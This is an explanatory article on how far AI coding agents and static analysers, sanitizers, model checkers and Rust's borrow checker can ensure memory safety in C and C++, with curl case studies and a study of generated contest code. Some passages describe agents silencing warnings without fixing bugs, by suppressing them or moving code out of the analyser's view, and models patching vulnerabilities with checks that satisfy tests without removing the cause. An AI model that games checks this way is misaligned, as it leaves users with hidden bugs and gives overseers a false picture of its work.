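# AI coding agents, static analysis and memory safety: how far AI-written code can be trusted

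## Memory errors, data races and the tools that look for them

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs programming tools and acts on their output in a loop. Programmers now use these agents for work in C and C++, where a memory-handling mistake can crash a program or let an attacker take it over. A program is memory safe if it never reads or writes memory it is not allowed to use at that moment. In C and C++, the programmer must ensure this. Rust, a newer language for the same kind of work, has a compiler that rejects code it cannot verify against its memory rules, except in sections where the programmer explicitly takes responsibility for following them.

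Some programmers argue that this difference between the languages matters less when an agent writes the code. An agent does not tire, and it can act on every warning from a static analyser, a tool that examines a program without running it. Whether that is enough depends on which errors the tools can find and how far a clean report from each tool can be trusted.

### The errors

A C program requests a block of memory with the function `malloc` and releases it with `free`. It uses the block through a pointer, which holds the block's address. C does not require any check that the program stays within the block's bounds or stops using the block once it is freed. Violations of memory safety include out-of-bounds accesses, which read or write beyond either end of a block; use-after-frees, which use a block after the program has released it; and double frees, which release the same block twice.

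A memory leak does not violate memory safety. The program fails to release a block it no longer needs, which can exhaust the machine's memory, but every access still goes to memory the program holds. Rust allows leaks even in safe code, so the designers of Rex, a system for running Rust extensions inside an operating system kernel, added a separate check against leak-prone functions such as `mem::forget`. Tiffany, Agvanian and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Need to Talk About the Actual Guarantees of Rust-based Systems* that this check covers only the extension, so a library the extension depends on can still leak.

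A data race occurs when two threads, parts of a program that run at the same time, access the same memory at once without coordination and at least one of them writes to it. For example, if one thread replaces a pointer and the length stored beside it while another reads both, the second thread can get the old pointer with the new length, and its next access may be out of bounds. Rust's *Data Races and Race Conditions* explains that safe Rust prevents data races but not race conditions in general. Threads that coordinate every access can still do things in the wrong order.

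Out-of-bounds accesses, uses after free, double frees and data races are all undefined behaviour, which means the language allows the compiled program to do anything. Compilers optimise on the assumption that undefined behaviour never happens. It covers more than most programmers expect. In C, even comparing a freed pointer with another pointer is undefined, though programmers sometimes do this after `realloc`, which resizes a block of memory, to check whether the block moved. One reason, according to Sebor (2021) in *add -Wuse-after-free*, is that the C committee wanted to allow for debugging hardware that halts on any use of an invalid pointer. When Sebor tried a new compiler warning on two large C projects, Glibc and Binutils, every warning was about a comparison of this kind, and Sebor considered none of the ones examined to be a real bug. So a program can contain undefined behaviour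 that no attacker could exploit.

Errors with freed memory can let an attacker take control of a program. Once a program has released a block, the allocator may give the same block to another part of the program, and a write through the stale pointer then changes that part's data. If the data includes the address of code to run next, an attacker who controls the write can choose what the program does. A double free can have the same result, because the allocator may then give one block to two parts of the program. The CERT C coding standard's rule on freed memory, which Qt's *CertC MEM30* reproduces, warns that attackers can exploit such errors to run arbitrary code. It rates the severity high and exploitation likely, and advises particular care with a `free` inside a loop or a conditional.

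### One double free, five tools

The following C code has exactly that fault. The function `fill` releases the buffer when it fails, and its caller releases it again.

```c
static int fill(char *buf, size_t n)
{
    if (n < 4) {
        free(buf);         /* error path */
        return -1;
    }
    buf[0] = 0;
    return 0;
}

void handle(size_t n)
{
    char *buf = malloc(n);
    if (buf == NULL)
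        return;
    fill(buf, n);
    free(buf);             /* second free whenever n < 4 */
}
```

Each function looks correct by itself. One frees the buffer if it fails, and the other frees the buffer because it allocated it. The error is that the code has no rule for which function should free the buffer, so after a failure both do.

An ordinary compiler warning would most likely miss it. GCC, the GNU project's compiler, has a `-Wuse-after-free` warning, and GCC's tests confirm that two consecutive calls to `free` on the same pointer trigger it. But in its first version, as Sebor described it, the warning checked only a few nearby statements within one function, plus any functions the compiler had merged into it, and did not evaluate conditions. If the first `free` is inside an `if`, GCC gives no warning, because the condition might rule out the later use. Here the first `free` depends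 on the condition `n < 4` and is in another function.

GCC also contains a bug-finding analyser, which programmers switch on with `-fanalyzer`. It follows paths through the program across function calls and tracks the conditions along each path. Red Hat's *Static analysis in GCC 10* (2020) shows its output for the simplest double free, which consists of a warning, the error's number in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, and two numbered events, the first `free` and the second. For the example above, the list of events should be longer, running from the allocation in `handle` into `fill`, down the branch where `n` is less than 4, through the first `free`, back to the caller and on to the second. The analyser can find this path only if it has access to the body of `fill` and reaches the path before hitting its own limits. In early versions, the number of program states it tracked could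 grow so large that it gave up part of the search.

GCC's static analyser can find real bugs, but it also raises false alarms. When a Red Hat engineer tried it on krb5 1.4.1, an old release of the Kerberos login software with a known double free, it found the bug with no false alarms. The report was 170 lines long, down from 1,187 before some tidying. Philippe (2023), in *Static analyzer (double-free)*, gave it a loop that counts from 0 to 9 and frees a block when the counter equals 5. The code frees the block only once, yet the analyser reported a double free. A plausible cause is that the analyser merges similar states to keep its work manageable and so loses the exact value of the counter. In early 2026, GCC's *Static Analyzer project* listed 52 warnings and support for C only, not C++.

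A sanitizer looks for errors while a program runs, using extra checks compiled into the code. The best-known one, AddressSanitizer, would stop the example, report "attempting double-free" and list where each `free` happened. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* documentation gives the typical slowdown as a factor of two and tells users to treat a report as almost certainly a true error. The exception is one check on containers, which can give false reports when only part of a program has the checks built in. AddressSanitizer catches the double free only if somebody runs `handle` with a size from 1 to 3, so a test suite that uses only buffers of 100 bytes would miss it. Fuzzing, which runs a program on very many generated inputs to provoke failures, makes it more likely that a small size gets tested but doesn't guarantee it. ThreadSanitizer looks for data races in a similar way, again only in the executions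 that take place.

A bounded model checker needs no test inputs. It translates the program into a logical formula and uses a solver to check whether any input leads to a violation. ESBMC, a checker for C and other languages, represents a pointer as the object it points to plus an offset into that object, and records whether each object is live, freed or never allocated. ESBMC's *Memory Model and Pointer Safety* lists "invalid pointer freed" among the resulting diagnostics, and a user who started the checker at `handle` should get that message, together with a value of `n` that triggers it. By default ESBMC also considers the case where `malloc` fails, so it would report an error if `handle` lacked its test for `NULL`. It checks for leaks only on request.

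The bound applies to loops. CBMC, a similar checker, replaces a loop with a fixed number of copies of its body. CProver's *Understanding Loop Unwinding* explains that with five copies, CBMC may miss a bug that first appears in the sixth iteration. To guard against this, CBMC can add an unwinding assertion after the last copy, which checks that the loop has ended by then. If CBMC proves that assertion too, the bound was large enough and the result covers every run. Versions from 6.0 on include these assertions by default, according to Debian's *cbmc* manual page. The example has no loops, so a bounded search of a repaired version can establish that no value of `n` causes a double free.

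For loops with no fixed limit, ESBMC offers a method called k-induction, which ESBMC's *Verification Algorithms* sets out in three conditions. Let B(k) mean that the checker finds no violation within k rounds of any loop, F(k) that no loop runs for more than k rounds, and I(k) that if the property holds through a stretch of rounds starting from arbitrary values, it also holds in the next one. Then:

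- if B(k) is false, the program has a bug, and the checker prints the run that shows it;
- if B(k) and F(k) both hold, the program is correct, because the search covered everything;
- if B(k) and I(k) both hold, the program is correct by induction, however long the loops run.

The checker starts at k = 1 and raises k until one of these cases applies or it runs out of time or memory.

The borrow checker, the part of the Rust compiler that enforces rules on who owns a value and how long references to it may last, approaches the fault from a different side. In Rust every block has one owner, and the owner's end releases the block. A direct translation of the example passes ownership of the buffer to `fill`:

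```rust
fn fill(mut buf: Vec<u8>) -> bool {
    if buf.len() < 4 {
        return false;
    }
    buf[0] = 0;
    true
}                          // fill releases buf on either path

fn handle(n: usize) {
    let buf = vec![0u8; n];
    fill(buf);             // ownership moves to fill
    drop(buf);             // error: use of moved value
}
```

This program does not compile. Rust's *Ownership and moves* gives a nearly identical case, in which a function `destroy_box` takes ownership of a block and frees it, and the compiler then forbids the caller to use the block. The blog Educated Guesswork shows the full text of such an error, E0382, which identifies the variable and the line where its value was moved. The compiler rejects the program whatever the value of `n`, without running a test or searching for the path that triggers the bug. If the programmer wants `handle` to keep the buffer,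 `fill` must instead declare in its signature, as the C version did not, that it only borrows the buffer, and a function that only borrows a buffer cannot free it.

Rust's rule also rejects some correct programs, such as Philippe's loop. A Rust translation that gives up ownership of the block when the counter equals 5 does not compile, because the borrow checker does not detect that this happens only once. GCC's analyser also warns about the loop, but that warning is a mistake its developers would like to remove. Rust's error follows from the rule, so the programmer has to restructure the code until it compiles.

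### Why no analyser is perfect

No analyser for languages such as C and Rust can find every error without raising false alarms and still always finish. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks. No procedure can decide correctly for every program whether the program has such a property, unless all programs have the property or none do. In practice, as Red Hat (2023) writes, "it's impossible to reason perfectly about the most interesting properties of source code."

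No method can perfectly detect double frees in every program. Suppose we take any program that has no memory errors and add two lines at its end that free the same block twice. The new program commits a double free exactly when the original finishes. A perfect detector could therefore determine, for every program, whether it finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. Strictly, these theorems concern machines with unlimited memory, but a real computer's states, though finite in number, are far too many to check one by one. It is still possible to prove that a particular program is correct, and proof assistants can check such proofs.

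Every tool therefore involves a trade-off. A sanitizer lacks full coverage, and ESBMC's k-induction may not finish. GCC's analyser sacrifices both exactness and coverage to be fast enough for daily work. Malcolm, the Red Hat engineer who develops it, added a note to GCC's manual that the analyser has both false positives and false negatives and is "a bug-finding tool, rather than a tool for proving program correctness." The borrow checker always finishes and, within safe code, accepts no program that breaks its rules, but it also rejects many programs that would have run correctly.

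Bug-finding static analysis reports likely errors and may miss others, while enforcing analysis rejects every program it cannot show to be free of a given class of error. GCC's analyser is a bug-finding tool, so even many empty reports from it do not prove that code is free of errors. When the Rust compiler, which enforces, accepts a program written wholly in safe code, the program has no use-after-free, double free or data race, provided that the compiler and the underlying libraries are correct. Out-of-bounds accesses are a partial exception because Rust generally handles them with run-time checks, which stop the program before the bad access.

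### Unsafe blocks, unsound functions and Miri

The proviso about libraries matters because some code cannot follow the rules the compiler enforces. Hardware drivers, calls into C, and many basic data structures need operations that the compiler cannot check, such as following a raw pointer. Rust permits these inside an unsafe block, a marked section of code where the programmer, rather than the compiler, is responsible for certain memory rules. According to *Behavior considered undefined*, a page of the Rust language reference, undefined behaviour is as illegal inside an unsafe block as outside it. The page's list of what counts as undefined behaviour is explicitly open-ended, because Rust has no formal model of what unsafe code may do.

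Programmers usually wrap an unsafe block in a function that other code can call as if it were safe. That is legitimate as long as no call from safe code can cause undefined behaviour. A function that fails this test is unsound, as this one is:

```rust
pub fn nth(v: &[u8], i: usize) -> u8 {
    unsafe { *v.get_unchecked(i) }
}
```

`get_unchecked` skips the usual bounds check, so a caller who writes no unsafe code can still read past the end of `v` by passing a large `i`. Adding one line that compares `i` with the length of `v` would make the function sound. Tiffany and colleagues stress that a caller cannot tell the two versions apart without reading their source. Few programs can avoid relying on unsafe code. They cite a study of the 500 most-used Rust packages in which more than half called into unsafe code, even without counting the standard library.

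The main tool for checking unsafe code is Miri, an interpreter that runs a Rust program step by step and checks each step against an approximation of the language's rules. It detects out-of-bounds accesses, use-after-free, reads of uninitialised memory, data races and, experimentally, violations of the rules for overlapping references. It also reports memory leaks separately. Miri reports an error when a test calls `nth` with an index beyond the end of the slice, but a test that uses only an index inside the slice passes.

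So Miri checks for many more kinds of error than a sanitizer does, but it has the same kind of limit, because it follows one execution at a time. If the outcome depends on chance, such as the order in which threads run, a user can have Miri try a range of random seeds, 64 by default, but this still covers only a small part of the possible orders. Miri also does not support networking or most calls into C. According to Rust's *Miri* documentation, the tool "fundamentally cannot ensure that your code is sound", because soundness depends on every possible safe caller and Miri runs only the callers it is given. Even specialists can blur this distinction. Tiffany and colleagues write that they used Miri to confirm that a piece of their code was sound, but a clean run could show only that Miri detected no undefined behaviour in the executions they tried.

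### The loop in which an agent works

A coding agent uses these tools much as a programmer does. The model writes or changes some code, and the surrounding software compiles it, runs a tool and returns the report to the model as text. The model then edits the code, and the cycle repeats until the reports are empty or the agent reaches a limit on time or cost. GCC's analyser should report the double free in `fill` as a list of numbered steps that points to both calls. Deleting either `free` will make the warning go away, but deleting the one in `handle` creates a leak whenever `fill` succeeds. The agent could also switch the warning off in the source, as human programmers do when they judge a warning harmless; Sebor did so for some of the pointer comparisons in GCC's own code. If the agent uses only a sanitizer and no test passes a size below 4, it never receives a report about the double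 free.

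## The argument that agents and static analysis can keep memory use correct

In December 2025 Stephen Ramsay published an essay called *If You're Going to Vibe Code, Why Not Do It in C?* To vibe code is to describe a program in ordinary language and let a model write it, often without reading the result. Over the decades programming languages have moved away from machine code to become easier for people to follow, but a model may not need that help. BSSw, a website for developers of scientific software, summarises Ramsay's question as why anyone would vibe code in a language designed with "human convenience and ergonomics in view". The model could write C, or even machine code. People could also use a new language designed to help them explain what they want to a model instead of to a compiler.

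Some of those conveniences also help a model. On the programmers' forum Hacker News, jillesvangurp replied that agents work better when their tools give automatic feedback on correctness and safety, which the C compiler does poorly. Robert Seacord, who convenes the international working group on the C standard, reports in *Generating Secure C Programs with AI* (2026) that AI greatly speeds up the writing of C scaffolding and tests. But he adds that an expert still has to look for undefined behaviour and "sneakily wrong code", a check that programmers skip if they don't read the code.

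### Keller's plan: prove a model, then generate C

In *Why Rust solves a Problem we no longer have*, Rochus Keller proposes a way to trust AI-written code without reading it. Keller compares Rust's ownership rules to seatbelts, needed because human programmers lose track of which part of a program owns a pointer. Keller argues that an AI does not forget and can track ten million pointers as easily as ten, so it makes little sense to have agents write Rust. Under Keller's proposal, agents would instead write a mathematical description of what the program must do, prove that the description is consistent with its safety rules, and generate C from it.

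Keller's example is a set of traffic lights at a crossing, where the north-south and east-west lights must never both be green. A person states that goal in plain language. The agent translates it into Event-B, a notation that describes a system by its variables, the events that change them, and invariants, which are conditions that must always hold. One invariant requires the east-west light to be red whenever the north-south light is green, and another requires the same with the directions swapped. A second model, or a new session of the first, then paraphrases the Event-B text in plain language so that the person can compare it with the original goal.

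Next the agent runs Rodin, the standard tool for Event-B, which tries to prove that every event preserves every invariant. If the agent has written an event that turns the east-west light green without requiring the north-south light to be red, the proof fails. The agent reads the counterexample, adds the missing condition and tries again. When all the proofs succeed, a translator produces C or Ada code, which Keller would treat as a "binary blob" that nobody reads.

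Keller points out that the Rust compiler would accept a program that turns both lights green, because that is a logic error, not a memory error. The borrow checker would indeed miss it, but a programmer could define a Rust type whose only values are the permitted combinations of lights, and safe code could then never produce the forbidden one.

Keller cites the driverless Line 14 of the Paris Métro as a precedent. Its engineers wrote over 110,000 lines of models in the B-Method, a relative of Event-B, and generated 86,000 lines of Ada from them. The tool's vendor and the metro's operator report that no bugs were found after the proof was complete. The method stayed rare because most programmers find proofs exhausting to write, and Keller expects agents to take over that work. Agents have done well at it so far. Claude has proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source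 libraries, as Smith reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

### An ordinary analyser and a tireless agent

Most C projects have no Event-B model. A simpler proposal keeps the C code and the usual analyser and has an agent handle everything the analyser reports. *Embracing Static Analysis in the AI Era* (Embedded Computing Design, 2026) defends this approach. It is by Quentin Ochem, chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells analysis tools. The agent receives lists of findings too long for people to work through, along with the code path that leads to each one. It explains the findings and proposes fixes, and the analyser then checks the changed code as a "deterministic oracle". Because the analyser follows fixed rules, its check does not depend on the model that wrote the fix. Ochem does not call the result proven, and he leaves a human to decide whether each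 fix is sound.

Vaughan's *Codex CLI for C and C++ Teams* (2026) applies this idea in standing instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent runs several groups of checks from clang-tidy, a widely used static analyser, and must run the tests under sanitizers before marking any work complete.

A stronger claim, that such a loop can replace a memory-safe language, needs three premises:

1. The analyser reports the errors.
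2. The agent repairs each reported error correctly.
3. The repairs add no new errors.

If all three are true, code with an empty report is safe.

With an enforcing analysis, the first premise is enough, because any program the analysis accepts is free of the errors it covers. If a repair fails, or fixes one use-after-free and creates another, the compiler rejects the program again. The second and third premises affect how long the loop takes, but not the memory safety of the accepted program. The agent can still bypass the check by putting code in an unsafe block, so the project has to forbid such blocks or review them separately.

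A bug-finding analysis does not satisfy the first premise, because the loop ends when no reports are left, even though errors may remain. The other two premises then matter as well, because no later check is certain to catch a bad repair. For example, an agent could respond to the double free in `fill` and `handle` by moving `fill` to another file. An analyser that examines one file at a time would no longer see the body of `fill` when it checked `handle`. The warning would disappear, but the program would still free the buffer twice.

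Evidence on difficult repairs does not favour the second and third premises. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six severe vulnerabilities from spring 2026, in software including the Linux kernel, Chrome and the mail server Exim. In some runs the model could revise its patch after feedback from a validator. The researchers counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and made no erroneous change to the program's behaviour. Both models had a low success rate, often fixing only some of the vulnerable paths or adding checks that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. The researchers deliberately chose complicated vulnerabilities, and not all of them were in C or C++, so agents may do much better on routine analyser warnings.

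Acting on every report is also risky when some reports are wrong. In November 2026 Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that uses AI to look for vulnerabilities in open-source code, sent 45 reports to the maintainers of curl, a C program and library for transferring data over networks. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three more were not bugs. The remaining report proposed replacing correct code with code that had the vulnerability it described, according to curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). The maintainers caught the mistake, but an agent told to resolve every report might have made the change.

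### How many errors an empty report can leave

A program can still contain many memory errors when the analyser reports none, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a program contains 1,000 memory errors and the analyser reports 60% of them. The agent correctly repairs 95% of those 600, or 570. In the other 30 cases, it changes the code so that the warning goes away but the error stays. The analyser now reports nothing, but 430 errors remain, 400 of which it never reported.

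More generally, if a program starts with N errors, the analyser reports a fraction d of them and the agent correctly repairs a fraction r of those reported, then N(1 − dr) errors remain, assuming the repairs add none. With 1,000 errors and d at 60%, a perfect agent would still leave 400. Raising d to 70% while r stays at 95% would leave 335. In this example, improving the analyser by ten percentage points removes more errors than making the agent perfect.

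Developers often tune analysers not to report doubtful cases, because people ignore tools that raise many false alarms. The analysers then miss more real errors. A team whose agent investigates every warning can use more sensitive settings, so the analyser will find more errors, though it isn't guaranteed to find them all.

Once the report is empty, a reviewer can look for errors the loop missed. If the reviewer catches 70% of the remaining 430 and the agent fixes those correctly, 129 are left, and an attacker may need only one. A reviewer that tends to miss the same errors as the author, as a second session of the same model might, could catch only 30% and leave 301.

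### What happened in curl

The maintainers of curl had already carried out much of this programme by hand. The project has almost 180,000 lines of C. By autumn 2025 the maintainers were running compilers at their strictest settings, five static analysers and continuous fuzzing, and they dealt with every warning, as Stenberg describes in *A new breed of analyzers*. Then a security researcher, Joshua Rogers, sent them a list of more than 200 further potential problems, most found with ZeroPath, an analyser that uses AI. The maintainers merged about 50 bug fixes from that list, and Rogers later sent two more lists, of 47 and 158 items.

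Most of these were small mistakes such as mixed-up variables, misread return codes and minor leaks, so the numbers do not measure how many exploitable memory errors the older tools had missed. They do show that code can still contain many mistakes after those tools report it clean. This is partly because an ordinary analyser examines the code as built for a particular configuration, and curl has too many configurations to build them all. ZeroPath reads the source without building it.

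An empty report from an AI scanner doesn't rule out vulnerabilities either, so another reviewer with different blind spots seems worth having. On August 24, 2026, Stenberg wrote that Anthropic's Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. Within days, a system from the security company Aisle produced 29 reports, and curl's maintainers accepted six as vulnerabilities, including a use-after-free. This account comes from *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (2026), by Aisle's Fort, and the company has a product to sell. But the maintainers decided which findings counted, and they rated all six low in severity. By October, Aisle's work over about a year had led to 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, according to Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026).

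Stenberg nevertheless sees no reason to leave C. In a comment under *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (2026), Stenberg credits good architecture, a good test suite and good tools with letting developers change code without fear. In the post, Stenberg reports that curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities so far in 2026, and that a memory-safe language would most likely have prevented 14 of them, or 17.3%. Stenberg emphasizes the other 67, which a Rust version would still have had. But the 14 are evidence against the idea that warnings and tests are enough, since they occurred in one of the most heavily checked C programs in the world.

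### Matsakis's case for a strict compiler

Niko Matsakis, who helped design Rust, thinks that agents make strict languages more useful. His *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)* (2026) describes agent-written programs that pass the first few tests and then fail the next one in a bizarre way because the agent misunderstood the logic. A type system, the rules a compiler uses to decide which operations a program may apply to which data, catches some of these mistakes before any test runs. Rust's type system also covers ownership, so it can ensure that a program closes its network connections. Matsakis admits he has an obvious interest in this conclusion. The developers of Bun, a JavaScript runtime, made a similar judgement when they chose to rely on compiler errors rather than a style guide.

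Agents' tirelessness is supposed to make C safe enough, but it also weakens the main complaint about Rust. The borrow checker rejects some correct programs, and people find it tedious to restructure code until it compiles. Ronacher (2026), in *Fast and Hard Code*, observes that some of the friction that mattered for humans does not matter for agents. If so, an agent can satisfy an enforcing analysis with little effort from the programmer, who still gets its guarantee.

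Programmers can seek that guarantee without rewriting everything. In *Can agentic coding raise the quality bar?*, Palmieri has agents move small pieces of C into Rust, so that the borrow checker and Miri cover more of the code with each step. Programmers can also keep the existing language and add stricter rules. *Building a Rust-style static analyzer for C++ with AI* (2026) describes rusty-cpp, a checker that reads comments marking C++ code as safe or unsafe and lets safe code directly call only other safe code. For C, Microsoft Research has used a model to write the annotations that a verifier needs to check existing programs. In each case AI does the tedious work, and a separate tool accepts or rejects it by fixed rules.

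Matsakis concedes that type systems show "the absence of bugs, but not the presence of correctness". Stenberg's 67 vulnerabilities are examples of what type systems can miss. Hellerstein's *No Room for Bugs* (2026) distinguishes universal properties, which every program should have, from arbitrary ones, which are specific to a program. Memory safety is universal, while a rule that each voter may vote only once is arbitrary. A language can enforce universal properties for every program its compiler accepts. The rule about Keller's traffic lights is arbitrary, so someone has to state it before any tool can check it.

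Matsakis asks in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (2026) who would state the propositions to be proved. Agents can be good at proving them, but programmers are unlikely to write them by hand and will probably leave that to the agent too. Matsakis would trust an agent with a requirement that is merely tedious to formalise. Other requirements can't be stated formally at all, such as a rule that a form must display a warning prominently. A proof also takes time and money, and people won't bother with one if a mistake would be less expensive.

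Keller's traffic-light example shows that a proved formal model can still omit something. Its invariants would hold if both lights stayed red forever, and the short model in the essay contains no event that changes a light. Keller presents the model only as a sketch, and the plain-language paraphrase is meant to expose such gaps. But a second session of the same AI model is the kind of reviewer most likely to miss what the first session missed. The invariants also do not cover pointers, so the memory safety of the generated C depends on the translator.

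### Does an AI forget?

The way agents work gives reasons to doubt Keller's claim that an AI does not forget, although measured error rates for generated C and C++ are the most direct test of it. A model works from the text in its limited context window, not from a table of every pointer in the program, and an agent has to search for or reload anything outside that window. Ochem warns that a model may lack key information for this reason. To track ten million pointers, an agent would need either their current state in its context or a reliable way to look it up.

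Laurence Tratt, in *Local Reasoning for Global Properties* (2026), finds that AI often writes a good function but struggles with code that requires understanding the whole program. The easiest sign to spot is many unnecessary defensive checks, which mislead later readers into thinking that impossible situations can occur. Memory ownership often requires this wider understanding, because a program may allocate a block in one file and release it in another. Rust reduces how much of the program an agent must consider at once, because a function's signature shows who must release a buffer.

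Even perfect recall would not be enough. `fill` and `handle` together take up about 20 lines, which any current model can hold in its context, but the agent still has to notice the double free.

AI tools do notice mistakes that people miss. One of the leaks in Rogers's reports had been in curl for over a decade. A function returned early when a message had the wrong length, so it skipped the call a few lines later that released the buffer. Stenberg thought the mistake was easy enough to spot in hindsight. Finding such an old mistake is impressive, but Keller's claim requires an agent that never makes mistakes of this kind.

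Keller's own plan does not rely on such an agent. Rodin checks every event, and Keller's example of a repair after a failed proof is to add a missing guard, a condition the agent left out. The protection comes from Rodin, which does not pass the model until someone adds that condition, much as the Rust compiler rejects a program that uses a buffer after transferring ownership of it.

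## How often generated C and C++ contains memory errors

Researchers can test Keller's claim that an AI does not lose track of pointers by having models write many programs and checking them for errors. The results depend heavily on which tool they use for checking.

### Contest programs written by models and by people

*The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) compares 8,918 C++ programs for 851 programming contest tasks. Three models with downloadable weights (Gemma 3 27B, LLaMA 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B) wrote 7,223 of them. Each model received the task and a short instruction to write a complete, efficient program, with no mention of security, and produced three solutions per task. People wrote the other 1,695 programs, at most two per task. These come from a 2021 dataset, so few if any of the people who wrote them had an AI assistant. The researchers ran each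 task's public tests where there were any, then two bug-finding analysers (cppcheck and clang-tidy), the sanitizers for memory errors and undefined behaviour, and the bounded model checker ESBMC.

The results from the two analysers did not suggest that the generated code was worse. Cppcheck flagged 34% to 46% of the generated programs, depending on the model, and 45% of the human-written ones. Clang-tidy flagged 28% to 34% of the generated programs and 59% of the human-written ones, a difference the researchers cannot explain. Most of cppcheck's findings were about code quality, such as values that a program stores but never uses, and longer programs have more of them. When the researchers allowed for length, generated programs had lower odds of a cppcheck warning than human-written ones.

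The sanitizers, by contrast, flagged 9.3% of the generated programs that compiled and 2.6% of the human-written ones. Both figures are underestimates, because they include programs that the sanitizers could not check for lack of public tests. Among programs that ran on at least one test, the rates were 15.5% for generated programs and 4.3% for human-written ones.

Part of this gap exists because the generated programs were worse solutions in general. The sanitizers flagged 614 of the 3,967 generated programs that ran and 43 of the 995 human ones, so the odds of being flagged (the number flagged divided by the number not flagged) were about 4.1 times as high for generated programs. This odds ratio fell to 2.15 (95% confidence interval 1.52 to 3.03) when Mahmud and colleagues fitted a statistical model that groups the solutions to each task and allows for the share of tests each program passed.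 The adjustment may remove too much of the gap, because a memory error can make a program fail a test.

The table shows how many of every 100 programs that compiled had each kind of sanitizer finding. One program can appear in several rows.

| Sanitizer finding | Generated | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Signed integer overflow or invalid shift | 5.05 | 0.66 |
| Heap buffer overflow | 2.39 | 0.24 |
| Out-of-bounds read or array index | 0.78 | 1.20 |
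| Use of a null pointer | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Division by zero | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| Stack buffer overflow | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Use-after-free | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Freeing a pointer that is not the start of its block | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The most common finding is signed overflow, which happens when a calculation gives a number too large for its type. C++ treats this as undefined behaviour, but it is not a memory error, because the calculation accesses no memory it shouldn't. It leads to a memory error only if the program then uses the wrong number as an index or a size. Rust's ownership rules do not prevent overflow, but safe Rust gives it a defined result, where the program halts or the number wraps around, depending on the build settings.

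Adding up the rows for out-of-bounds accesses, use-after-free and invalid frees gives at most 3.5 affected programs per 100 generated ones and 1.5 per 100 human ones. The generated-to-human ratio for memory errors in this narrow sense is therefore a little over two, compared with 3.6 for all sanitizer findings. Including null pointer errors, which usually just crash the program, would add about 0.6 per 100 to the generated figure. Human programs did worse in one row, out-of-bounds reads and indexes. Cppcheck similarly warned about buffer bounds in 5.2% of human programs and almost none of the generated ones.

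Use-after-free is rare, at rates that correspond to four of the 6,580 generated programs and one of the 1,665 human programs. Contest programs usually keep their data in standard containers such as `vector`, which release their own memory, so the author seldom has to decide which function should free a block. The study therefore provides little evidence about the mistake in `fill` and `handle`, or about ownership mistakes in general, which Rust was designed to prevent and Keller expects an AI to avoid.

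### First drafts against accepted solutions

The two groups of programs had different histories before anyone compared them. A contest judge had accepted every human solution, and its author may have submitted several failed versions first. The generated programs were first drafts. The models could not compile or run anything, and nobody returned the tools' findings to them for repair. Of the generated programs that ran on tests, 19% passed all of them, compared with 75% of the human ones. (Accepted solutions should pass nearly always. Perhaps the researchers' test harness rejects some valid answers to tasks that have more than one.)

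The order reverses among programs that passed every test, where the sanitizers flagged 14 of 764 generated programs (1.8%) and 27 of 748 human-written ones (3.6%). This comparison is more relevant to teams that only accept code that passes their tests, as most teams with coding agents would. But the counts are small, and only a fifth of the generated programs passed every test, so those that did probably solve easier tasks.

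The models are also much weaker than those programmers use as agents in late 2026, and Mahmud and colleagues make no claim about frontier models. In each of the three rounds of generation, the sanitizers flagged between 8.2% and 10.3% of each model's compiled programs, so chance in a single round does not explain the gap. Contest programs are short and normally run in a single thread, so this benchmark cannot measure how often models write data races.

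### The sanitizers and the model checker flag different programs

The ESBMC results reversed this order, with violations reported in 60.1% of the human programs on which the tool reached a verdict and 56.9% of the generated ones. Among programs that had also run on a test, the odds ratio was 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.92).

One reason is that ESBMC checks every possible input, including inputs that the contest rules exclude. Integer overflow accounts for 1,261 of the 2,058 programs in which ESBMC reported a violation. One of Gemma's programs reads a number `n`, creates a vector of `n` elements and later computes `n - 1`. ESBMC reports that the subtraction overflows when `n` is the smallest possible integer, about minus two billion. No test uses such a value, because a list cannot have a negative length. A real run would not reach the subtraction either, since the C++ library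 throws an exception when a program tries to create a vector of that size. The counterexample seems to come from how ESBMC models vectors.

ESBMC also missed real errors. Another of Gemma's programs counts how many times it can subtract a divisor from a number before reaching zero. For large inputs, the loop runs more than two billion times and the counter overflows. The sanitizers caught this on three of the eight tests, but ESBMC reported no violation. The researchers had limited it to ten iterations of each loop and switched off the unwinding assertions, which would have reported that the loop was unfinished.

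*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) reports that Tihanyi and colleagues used ESBMC, a formal verification tool, to check 331,000 C programs from nine older models and found at least 62% of them vulnerable. The study had no human programs for comparison. In the contest data, ESBMC flagged human programs at nearly the same rate, so a high failure rate from ESBMC is weak evidence about AI in particular.

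Only 4,962 programs compiled and had at least one public test, so only these could get a result from both tools. The sanitizers flagged 657 of them, ESBMC flagged 1,280, and both flagged 120. If the tools flagged programs independently of each other, the expected overlap would be

4,962 × (657 / 4,962) × (1,280 / 4,962) ≈ 169.

An overlap below the chance level suggests tools that complement each other unusually well, but missing verdicts explain most of the shortfall. ESBMC did not flag 537 of the programs that the sanitizers caught. It ran out of time on 290 of these, could not parse 145 and stopped with an error on three, so it declared only 99 of them free of violations. Leaving out every program without an ESBMC verdict gives this table:

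| | ESBMC found a violation | ESBMC found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizers flagged it | 120 | 99 | 219 |
| Sanitizers did not | 1,160 | 783 | 1,943 |
| Total | 1,280 | 882 | 2,162 |

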